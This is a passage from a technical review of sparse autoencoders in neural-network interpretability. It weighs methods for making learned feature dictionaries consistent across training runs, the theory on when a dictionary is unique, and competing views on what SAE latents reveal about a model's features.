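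The test on real activations is harder to interpret. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Tang and colleagues treat the mean activation vector of each image class as a true feature and use 30 of these class means as anchors. With these anchors, the share of class means that have a TopK SAE encoder row with a cosine similarity above 0.95 rises from 0 to 24 per cent, and the average best similarity rises from 0.52 to 0.85. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so matches between anchored latents and their own anchors can account for at most 3 of those 24 percentage points.

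However, the anchors are the same kind of vector as the supposed truth, and all class means may share a large component, the average over all images. Suppose each class mean is this common vector plus its own part, which is 0.4 times as long and at right angles to everything else. Any two class means then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.4²) = 0.86, and the cosine would be higher for closely related classes, such as two dog breeds. A latent anchored to one class could therefore score well on many others without representing what distinguishes them. Subtracting the common vector before the comparison would show how much of the gain remains.

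Neither test compares separate runs. If one did, the anchored latents would agree almost perfectly because every run has the same anchors, so a fair measure of agreement would have to leave those latents out.

### Keeping the rows inside the data

Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, which require every decoder row to lie in the convex hull of the activation vectors, so that each row is a weighted average of real data points. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as first summarising the data by a set of cluster centres and then learning the rows from those centres.

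In the running example, the convex hull is the line segment from (1,0) to (0,1), so a row such as (0.71, −0.71) is no longer possible. But both orderings of the correct dictionary, and their midpoint, still have all their rows on this segment, so the earlier averaging argument still applies and the loss is still not convex.

A narrow hull can by itself produce agreement between runs. If every activation vector lies within 22 degrees of some common direction, so does every weighted average of them. Any two rows are therefore at most 44 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.72. Every latent would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, even if the rows were drawn at random from the hull. Comparing the results with random rows from the same hull would separate this effect from anything the SAE learned.

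According to Nelson and colleagues, Fel and colleagues found that the constraint improves agreement between dictionaries. Choi and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because they could not get stable results with it in their settings.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, test an L2 penalty on encoder and decoder weights. This is a surprising way to make training repeatable, because the penalty is the same for every ordering of the latents, and in a linear autoencoder it doesn't favor any rotation of the code. In their main experiments, the decoder rows also have length one, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder weights.

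It still greatly increases agreement. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, the share of latents that pass Paulo and Belrose's strict test across three seeds rises from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. On images of handwritten digits, with an L1 penalty on the activities instead of TopK, it rises from under 2 to 22.5 per cent.

These shares count only live latents, which Jedryszek and Crook define as those whose encoder and decoder rows have a cosine above 0.1. On Pythia with k = 40, all 16,384 latents are alive without the penalty and only 1,699 with it. The number of shared latents rises from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699). This is a much smaller increase than the rise in their share, and the penalty leaves nine tenths of the dictionary dead.

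TopK probably makes this loss worse. When a latent is outside the top k, only the penalty acts on its encoder row, so the row keeps shrinking and it becomes harder and harder for the latent to get back into the top k.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. This would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement falls as the number of latents grows. Jedryszek and Crook did not train the natural control, an SAE that starts with about 1,500 latents and has no weight penalty.

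They also measure how useful latents are for steering, where a latent's decoder row is added to the network's activations to push the generated text towards the latent's concept. The success rate rises from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent with the penalty, but this counts only latents with a valid automatic explanation. All 300 sampled latents had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If the trials for the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 72 successes in 900 trials, or 8.0 per cent.

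A more direct approach is to make agreement part of the loss. Jedryszek and Crook describe a method by Marks and colleagues (2024) that trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Because the training rewards agreement among those SAEs, their agreement is not evidence that the features are right. Only a comparison with SAEs from a separate training run could provide that.

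### Signs, overlapping rows and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues look for the causes of disagreement in the design of the TopK SAE and change three parts of it. They call the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE).

The first change is to use AbsTopK, the signed version of TopK described earlier. One latent can then replace two latents with opposite decoder rows, but each solution again has up to 2ⁿ times as many equivalent copies.

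The second change is a penalty on overlap between decoder rows. If two rows are nearly parallel, raising one activity and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes the reconstruction, so the data barely determine how to divide the activity between them. To prevent this, the reconstruction Dᵀz should have about the same length as the code z. When this holds for every sufficiently sparse code, Dᵀ has the restricted isometry property, a term from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

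Checking every combination of latents would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues consider only the 2k latents with the largest raw encoder outputs for each input. They form the matrix of inner products between those latents' decoder rows and penalise the mean squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. For two rows with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the penalty is c². For a larger set, the penalty sums each row's squared cosines with the other rows, then averages those sums over all the rows.

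Only one version of iSAE includes the third change, a five-step encoder. After each step, a learned matrix feeds the current code back into the encoder, so an active latent can suppress or support others before the next selection.

On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean matched similarity between seeds is 0.61 for TopK and 0.94 with signed activities. Adding the overlap penalty gives 0.93, and adding the five-step encoder as well gives 0.999. Part of the increase from 0.61 to 0.94 comes from how Nelson and colleagues generate the data. The true activities can be positive or negative, so an SAE with only positive activities needs two latents for each direction, but here it has only one.

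The results on real activations are less clear. The table covers sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 40, trained on activations from Pythia 160M and the vision model DINOv2. Code overlap is computed after matching latents between two runs. It is the number of latents active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Model | Type | Squared error | Row similarity | Code overlap |
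|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia | With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia | With five-step encoder too | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | With overlap penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | With five-step encoder too | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

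Signed activities give the most similar dictionaries on both models, but with slightly higher error. Since they also increase the number of equivalent copies, this is further evidence that the number of copies is not what makes runs disagree. The overlap penalty makes the dictionaries a little less similar, and it improves the overlap of the SAE's own codes only on DINOv2. When a separate solver computes the codes from the learned dictionaries, the penalty raises their overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. The penalty therefore makes the codes less ambiguous, as intended, but this does not always improve the codes that the encoder produces.

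On both models, the five-step encoder has the lowest error, but its runs agree least with each other. Nelson and colleagues infer that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's capacity. A more flexible encoder may also give training more ways to reach a low error, which would make the runs differ more.

Greater repeatability also doesn't guarantee better results in the downstream tests on Pythia. One test switches off the latents for one concept and checks that only classifiers for that concept get worse. Signed TopK, the most repeatable version, scores 0.031, while the other three score between 0.043 and 0.044. Another test removes a misleading cue from a classifier. Ordinary TopK does best there, with 0.381 against 0.348 for iSAE without the five-step encoder and 0.293 with it.

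### Solving for every code

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), uses the alternating scheme of classical dictionary learning. For each input, it runs 30 steps of an iterative solver to approximate the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that this kind of training fails when there are many features. ConSDL adds two fixes. First, it keeps the set of active latents that the solver found but refits their activities without the penalty. In the running example with λ = 0.2, this restores the activities from 0.9 to 1. Second, it penalizes pairs of latents that are active on the same input and have very similar decoder rows. This discourages the proportional splits that don't increase an L1 penalty. It doesn't affect a latent split by input, because the parts are never active together.

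Neither change removes the reordered copies of each solution or makes the problem convex. If ConSDL makes runs agree, it must do so by steering them towards similar minima.

On synthetic data, ConSDL recovers the true directions and their activities almost perfectly in all 16 settings that Choi and colleagues test. They vary the number of true directions from 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 dimensions, and make some directions increasingly rare. When all directions are equally common, the similarity of a TopK SAE to the truth falls from 0.98 with the fewest directions to 0.18 with the most. Computing better codes for the trained SAE barely helps when its dictionary is bad, so the sparse coding has to take place during training.

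Across these settings and seven methods, agreement between seeds correlates with recovery at 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the activities. This supports using agreement as a proxy for recovery when the data are sparse mixtures of fixed directions. But the comparison pools easy and hard settings, and easy settings raise both agreement and recovery, so the correlation does not show that the more repeatable of two methods is more accurate on the same data.

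The comparison on real activations covers CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, each with three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds. The table gives the results for CLIP with 12,288 latents, of which about 128 are active. Activity correlation measures how closely the activities of matched latents correlate across inputs. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, each to explain the part of the input that the earlier ones left unexplained.

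| Type | Row similarity | Activity correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| iSAE, one-step encoder | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

This is one of the settings that favour ConSDL most. Averaged over all 36 settings, its row similarity is 0.84, which is 17.6 per cent above the average of the six other methods but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. Its average activity correlation is 0.78, which is 13.3 per cent above the best of the other methods.

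ConSDL's lead may be partly due to how Choi and colleagues chose the settings. For TopK and iSAE, k fixes the sparsity. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, they considered penalty weights that gave a sparsity within 15 per cent of the target, and chose the one with the highest product of row similarity and usable latents (those that are neither dead nor near-duplicates), so they tuned ConSDL partly on the quantity that the comparison measures.

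Removing the two repairs shows what each contributes and how agreement can rise for a bad reason. Every version in the next table has 12,288 latents, of which 108 to 133 are active.

| Version | CLIP: row similarity | CLIP: duplicates | Pythia: row similarity | Pythia: duplicates | Pythia: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitted activities | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 | 0 |
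| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Refitting removes the dead latents on Pythia and raises the explained variance from 69 to 92 per cent. On CLIP, sparse coding alone produces dictionaries that are more similar across runs than the full method's, but three quarters of its latents are near-duplicates. If two runs both contain many copies of the same directions, most latents will have a close match in the other run. The similarity penalty lowers agreement on CLIP, so the full method's agreement is not just the result of every run obeying the same constraint.

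It is less clear whether ConSDL's features are also more useful. Choi and colleagues test how well the best one or five latents can classify images and texts. With a single latent on CLIP, ConSDL scores 0.52 and the next best method scores 0.49. With five latents, ConSDL scores 0.50 on DINOv2 and 0.78 on Pythia, while the best methods score 0.54 and 0.80. ConSDL's latents are often more specific. For example, a ReLU SAE on CLIP has one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL has several for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. That can be an advantage, but dividing a concept more finely does not necessarily bring the features closer to how the network divides it.

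The main drawback is the extra computation. On Pythia with 12,288 latents, training takes about 10 times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing codes afterwards takes about 22 times as long. All four networks in the comparison are small, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

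## What can one trained autoencoder tell us about a model's features?

Even a perfectly repeatable training method could keep returning directions that the network doesn't use. Three questions need separate answers:

- Does the objective have a single best dictionary, up to reordering?
- Does training find that dictionary?
- Does the network itself use the directions in it?

Agreement between runs provides direct evidence only about the first two questions, but a researcher who names a latent is usually making a claim about the third.

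Suppose a network has four directions at right angles, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a picture of a coloured shape by adding the direction for its colour to the direction for its shape. A red square has the activation vector (1,0,1,0), and a blue circle has (0,1,0,1). A "separate" dictionary has one latent for each colour and each shape. A "combined" dictionary has one latent for each of the four possible objects, and its rows have length one, such as (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) for the red square.

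### When a dictionary fixes the code

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same vector, (1,1,1,1), as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. The combined dictionary therefore has two codes for this input. Both reconstruct it exactly, and each has two latents active at strength 1.41, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2.83, so the loss is the same for both.

The two codes exist because the four rows are linearly dependent (red square plus blue circle minus red circle minus blue square is zero). The spark of a dictionary is the number of rows in its smallest linearly dependent set. Any three rows of the combined dictionary are independent, so its spark is 4.

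If the spark is greater than 2k, an input has at most one exact code with k or fewer active latents. If it had two, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the decoder would map it to zero. The corresponding decoder rows, at most 2k of them, would then be dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. Conversely, if some set of 2k or fewer rows is dependent, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two codes, as with the coloured shapes. The combined dictionary has a spark of 4, so a picture with one object has only one code with a single active latent, but a picture with two objects can have more than one code with two active latents.

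In d dimensions, a dictionary with more than d rows has a spark of at most d + 1, and random rows reach this limit almost surely. At this limit, codes for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, could be unique for k up to 384. But a single pair of parallel rows lowers the spark to 2, and the spark doesn't measure how close rows are to being dependent. When rows are nearly dependent, a large change in the code can change the reconstruction only slightly.

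### When the data fix the dictionary

Even with a high spark, the dictionary is unique only if the data contain enough different combinations of latents. If every input activates the same two latents, for example, all the data lie in one plane, and any two linearly independent rows in that plane can replace the originals.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that for every dictionary with a spark above 2k, there is a dataset that the dictionary reconstructs exactly with at most k active latents per input, and that determines the dictionary up to reordering and scaling. Any dictionary with the same number of rows that reconstructs the dataset under the same limit is a reordered and scaled copy of the original.

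The proof uses enough training vectors for each combination of k latents that at least k of those vectors must also share a combination in the rival dictionary. Because these k vectors span a k-dimensional subspace, both combinations must span that same subspace. With k = 2, the data determine the plane spanned by latents 1 and 2 and the plane spanned by latents 1 and 3, which meet only along the direction of latent 1. A combinatorial argument over all such subspaces then shows that the rival dictionary must have a row along each latent's direction.

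The theorem's guarantee holds if the data include k + 1 vectors, with randomly drawn activities, for every combination of k latents. For 4,096 latents and k = 32, that is about 4 × 10⁸¹ vectors. Far fewer may be enough, but no SAE is trained on anywhere near that many. The theorem also assumes that reconstruction is exact and that any alternative solution has the same width, so it can't be used to determine which width is right.

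A small experiment in *Position* used 50,000 vectors, each combining three of 16 random directions in eight dimensions. By Hillar and Sommer's count, that is enough data for the dictionary to be unique with a probability above 95 per cent. TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, but SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. An SAE may therefore fail to find the sparse solution even when it is unique. Training may not be the only cause of the gap, because the L1 objective may also have a different optimum.

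These results concern free codes, but Cui and colleagues prove a version for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no biases or L1 penalty. They consider the limit in which inputs contain at most one feature, and assume that no two true directions have a positive inner product. If the SAE uses the true dictionary, an input along one true direction then activates that direction's latent at full strength, and ReLU sets all the others to zero. The true dictionary therefore reconstructs such inputs exactly, and they state that it is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many latents as true features.

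The uniqueness claim is too strong for ReLU. Suppose we add the inputs (−1,0) and (0,−1) to the running example and give the SAE four latents, one for each input. This setup meets all the conditions. If we rotate all four rows by the same angle, they still form two pairs of opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles to each other. Because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, each pair reproduces the input's component along its own line, so the reconstruction is exact at every angle.

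The rotated solution is possible because nothing limits the number or the sum of the activities. An L1 penalty would rule it out because, as in the linear autoencoder, rotating the rows raises the L1 norm of the codes. TopK with k = 1 would also rule it out.

The condition on inner products is also restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, that limit is 1,536, and SAEs for that model often have more than ten times as many latents.

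### The round-trip argument

*Position* gives a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be consistent. Suppose an SAE has the round-trip property, meaning that decoding any code with at most k active latents and then encoding the result returns the same code. Then no two such codes can have the same reconstruction, because the encoder would have to return both for one input. The decoder's spark must therefore be above 2k.

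This determines the code for a given dictionary, but not the dictionary itself. To show that the dictionary is also determined, *Position* relies on Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires training data with the coverage described above.

The round-trip property is also impossible for the SAEs in question. Let latents i and j be active at strengths t and s. The encoder's value for latent i is

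t(eᵢ · dᵢ) + s(eᵢ · dⱼ) + a constant,

and it has to equal t for all positive t and s. This requires eᵢ · dⱼ = 0 for every other latent j, and eᵢ · dᵢ = 1. Decoder rows that allow this are linearly independent, so there can't be more latents than dimensions. The argument applies whenever k is at least 2. It leaves out exactly the wide dictionaries for which *Position* wants a guarantee.

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activation vectors by encoding and then decoding them, whereas the round trip starts from a code, so training doesn't target the round-trip property either. *Position* connects the two by assuming zero reconstruction error and a training set in which every possible sparse code occurs, and acknowledges that this can't be verified on finite data. The consistency it measures in TopK SAEs is still evidence, but the round-trip argument doesn't explain that consistency.

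### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. They construct a dictionary for which every accurate continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. One such dictionary, for k = 2, has the rows (1,0), (0,1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (1,1) can be reconstructed with activities of 1 on each of the first two rows or about 0.75 on each of the last two.

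An L1 penalty would favour the second code here, because its L1 norm is 1.49, compared with 2 for the first. In the picture of two coloured shapes, L1 does not distinguish between the codes either.

The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. All the rows in its construction lie in a k-dimensional space, so k well-chosen latents can represent every point in it, and sparsity hardly restricts the code. A real SAE's dictionary spans hundreds of dimensions. The rival encoder may also use negative activations, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. The paper's abstract also claims that different training runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes, but the evidence for this is experimental.

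To find out when the codes are stable, Nelson and colleagues use the restricted isometry property, which was the basis of their overlap penalty. For a code z, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

with δ below 1 if the lower limit is to have any force. Unlike the spark, this condition allows for errors. Suppose that two codes for the same input both have reconstructions within a distance ρ of it. The reconstruction of their difference then has length at most 2ρ. If the condition holds for that difference, the two codes are at most 2ρ/√(1 − δ) apart.

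The approximate form of the property covers only the latents active in either of two inputs drawn from the data, rather than every sufficiently sparse code. In the combined dictionary, if every picture has one object, two pictures involve at most two latents, whose rows have a cosine of 0 or ½, so the condition holds with δ = ½. If pictures can have two objects, two pictures can involve all four latents. Some combination of the four rows is zero, so δ is 1 and there is no guarantee. The condition thus depends on the data as well as the dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues point out that their guarantee may not extend to other data.

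This is the condition behind their theorem that two accurate SAEs nearly agree, up to order and sign. The proof also makes two assumptions about the codes:

- Each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs have in common, and for any two latents, there are pairs of inputs that activate one each and share no active latent.
- When a set of k latents is active, their strengths vary freely over some region, so that the data fill all k dimensions.

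Nelson and colleagues revised the second assumption after translating their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The original version was too weak for the proof.

Hierarchies of concepts violate the first assumption. If a labrador latent is active only when a dog latent is, any two inputs that share the labrador latent also share the dog latent. So the theorem doesn't cover the dictionary a person might prefer for such data.

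Current reconstruction errors are also too large for a useful guarantee. In Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAE for Pythia 160M, the mean squared error is 0.166 for activation vectors of length one, so a typical ρ is about 0.41. Even with δ = 0, the simple bound above would allow two codes to differ by 0.81, and the codes are only about 0.9 long.

Sometimes no method could recover the right code. In an example from Cui and colleagues, there are three true directions, (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite directions partly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right dictionary gives the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the vector perfectly but misses the third feature and makes the first look strongest. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 + t and t give the same vector for every t ≥ 0, so the vector doesn't determine the true strengths.

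Conversely, the codes can be meaningful even when the directions look like noise. Hillar and Sommer describe a dictionary trained on small patches of natural images that a random matrix had compressed to half their size. The learned rows looked random, but correlating each latent's activity with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. In such a case, a latent's activity is a better guide to what it represents than its direction is.

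### When the best solution is the wrong one

The rotated four-latent SAE has zero error even after a turn of 45 degrees, when every row is at least 45 degrees from every true direction. Tang and colleagues report a similar result in an experiment with four true directions, where the loss was close to zero but the learned encoder and decoder rows matched none of them. Their explanation is that zero loss only requires the SAE to reconstruct each feature correctly, and many sets of weights do that when there are more latents than features.

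Their loss has no L1 penalty, and adding one would remove the rotated solutions in the four-latent example. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust low reconstruction error on its own. It also applies to TopK SAEs when k is too large, because with k = 2 every rotation of the four-latent SAE still reconstructs its inputs exactly.

Tang and colleagues also describe the true dictionary as a solution with near-zero loss, but their bound does not prove this in general. For n features whose largest inner product is M, the bound is n²M² times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero. Their benchmark has 1,000 features and M = 0.1, so the bound there is 10,000 times that loss.

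Sparsity can itself select the wrong dictionary. Suppose the data consist of the four coloured objects, one per picture and all equally common, and the SAE has four latents. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every picture exactly, but the separate one needs two latents at strength 1, for an L1 norm of 2, while the combined one needs only one latent at strength 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours the combined dictionary. TopK with k = 1 also favours it, because the separate dictionary can't reconstruct a picture exactly with one latent. With a larger k, the two dictionaries tie.

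For k = 1, the combined dictionary is unique, because four inputs that all point in different directions need one row each. Every training run could therefore converge to it without producing a latent for red.

The same tendency to align latents with whole inputs leads to one row per data point in very wide dictionaries. Here it requires no extra latents, because two colours and two shapes make exactly four objects.

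One can object that the combined features are the natural ones for these data. The SAE receives four vectors and returns four directions, and only the person who built the example knows that the vectors were made from colours and shapes. The result could change if some pictures showed only a colour or only a shape. With λ = 0.1 and freely chosen codes, the separate dictionary has a lower loss than the combined one once such pictures make up more than about 15 per cent of the data.

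The objection is good, but the four vectors contain some evidence of colour and shape. The step from red circle to red square is the same as the step from blue circle to blue square, so the vectors span only three dimensions. The sparsity penalty does not reward this regularity.

Whether the network uses colour as a feature depends on what its later layers do with these vectors, and an SAE's loss contains no information about those layers. Even an intervention may not answer the question. Replacing blue with red in the vector for a blue circle produces the vector for a red circle, which any network that can handle all four objects would treat correctly. The red direction alone would be a better test, because a network that processes colour separately from shape should respond to it as fully red. But that input never occurs in these data, so the two descriptions are equivalent on them.

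### Four views of SAE features

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters for the use of SAEs.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against reading a dictionary as the network's own list of features. A canonical list would be unique, complete and made up of atomic features, which have no smaller parts. They combine latents from different SAEs to show that SAE dictionaries are incomplete. They also train "meta-SAEs" on the decoder rows of other SAEs, and find that latents in a large SAE often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. In the example above, the red-square row is a rescaled sum of the red and square rows.

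On this view, a name describes a latent in an SAE of a particular size, and a larger SAE may divide the concept differently. A latent for red squares would be poorly suited to removing colour, because ablating it also removes the shape, and steering with it adds both. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing an SAE size to suit the task. Their argument doesn't settle whether the network treats "red square" as one thing, since a row can have a sparse decomposition even if the network doesn't use it.

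*Position* treats consistency between runs as a requirement for serious claims. If latents change with the seed, other researchers can't replicate the explanations built on them, and researchers have to name the latents again for every SAE. Steering, ablation and the removal of unwanted knowledge also assume that the latent is a well-defined object. *Position* accepts exploratory work with a single run, but asks for measured stability for claims about causes or safety.

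In one of its experiments, a language model rated the similarity of automatic explanations for matched latents from two SAEs on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the results suggest that a latent's name usually still applies in another run if that run learns a similar direction, and often doesn't otherwise.

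However, a latent can be right even if it doesn't recur across training runs. *Position* reports a synthetic test with 80 true directions and 160 latents. The 80 latents that best matched the true directions had a similarity to them of 0.95, but the similarity between runs, measured over all 160 latents, was only 0.77. The surplus latents can therefore lower agreement between runs even when every run has found the true directions. A latent that doesn't recur needs more evidence, but its absence from another run doesn't show that it is wrong.

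On a more pragmatic view, a latent can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as one practical decomposition among several, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating them as one valid approximate decomposition. They advise intervening on a feature to test whether it is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and whether its effect is specific to that behaviour.

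Nelson and colleagues' results give this view some support. Their four types of SAE differed widely in how well the codes of separate runs agreed, but all four detected known concepts from a few latents with almost the same accuracy (0.906 to 0.909). An application that only needs to detect concepts may therefore not need an SAE whose codes are reproducible across runs.

Whether the SAE's dictionary is unique matters less for steering than for ablation. Adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect on the network whichever SAE the vector came from, so the result of a steering experiment depends only on the network and that vector. Successful steering doesn't show that the vector is the network's only or usual way of representing the concept. Ablation subtracts a latent's current contribution, which depends on how the SAE divides the input among all its latents. If another dictionary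 divides the input differently, ablating its closest latent can have a different effect. A latent's name also depends on this division if it is based on the inputs that activate the latent.

When runs learn different directions that span the same subspace, a claim about the whole subspace may be safer than one about a single direction. Suppose one run of the four-latent SAE learns the true rows and another learns them rotated by 45 degrees. For the input (1,0), ablating the active latent in the first run leaves (0,0), while ablating one of the two active latents in the second leaves (½, ½) or (½, −½). Removing the whole plane leaves (0,0) in both runs. The claim that the plane carries the information is therefore repeatable, although claims about its individual latents are not.

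A researcher who takes this approach would name what varies across the subspace and ablate the subspace as a whole. Steering would still require choosing a direction within it, perhaps using labelled examples, because the directions the SAE learned there are arbitrary. *Position* mentions agreement between subspaces only as a subject for future research, so such claims have no accepted standard yet.

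Subspace claims can also be too broad to be informative. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 spread over most of its 768 dimensions, and removing a subspace that large would disturb nearly everything the layer represents. Subspace claims are more promising for small groups of latents that span a few dimensions and recur together.
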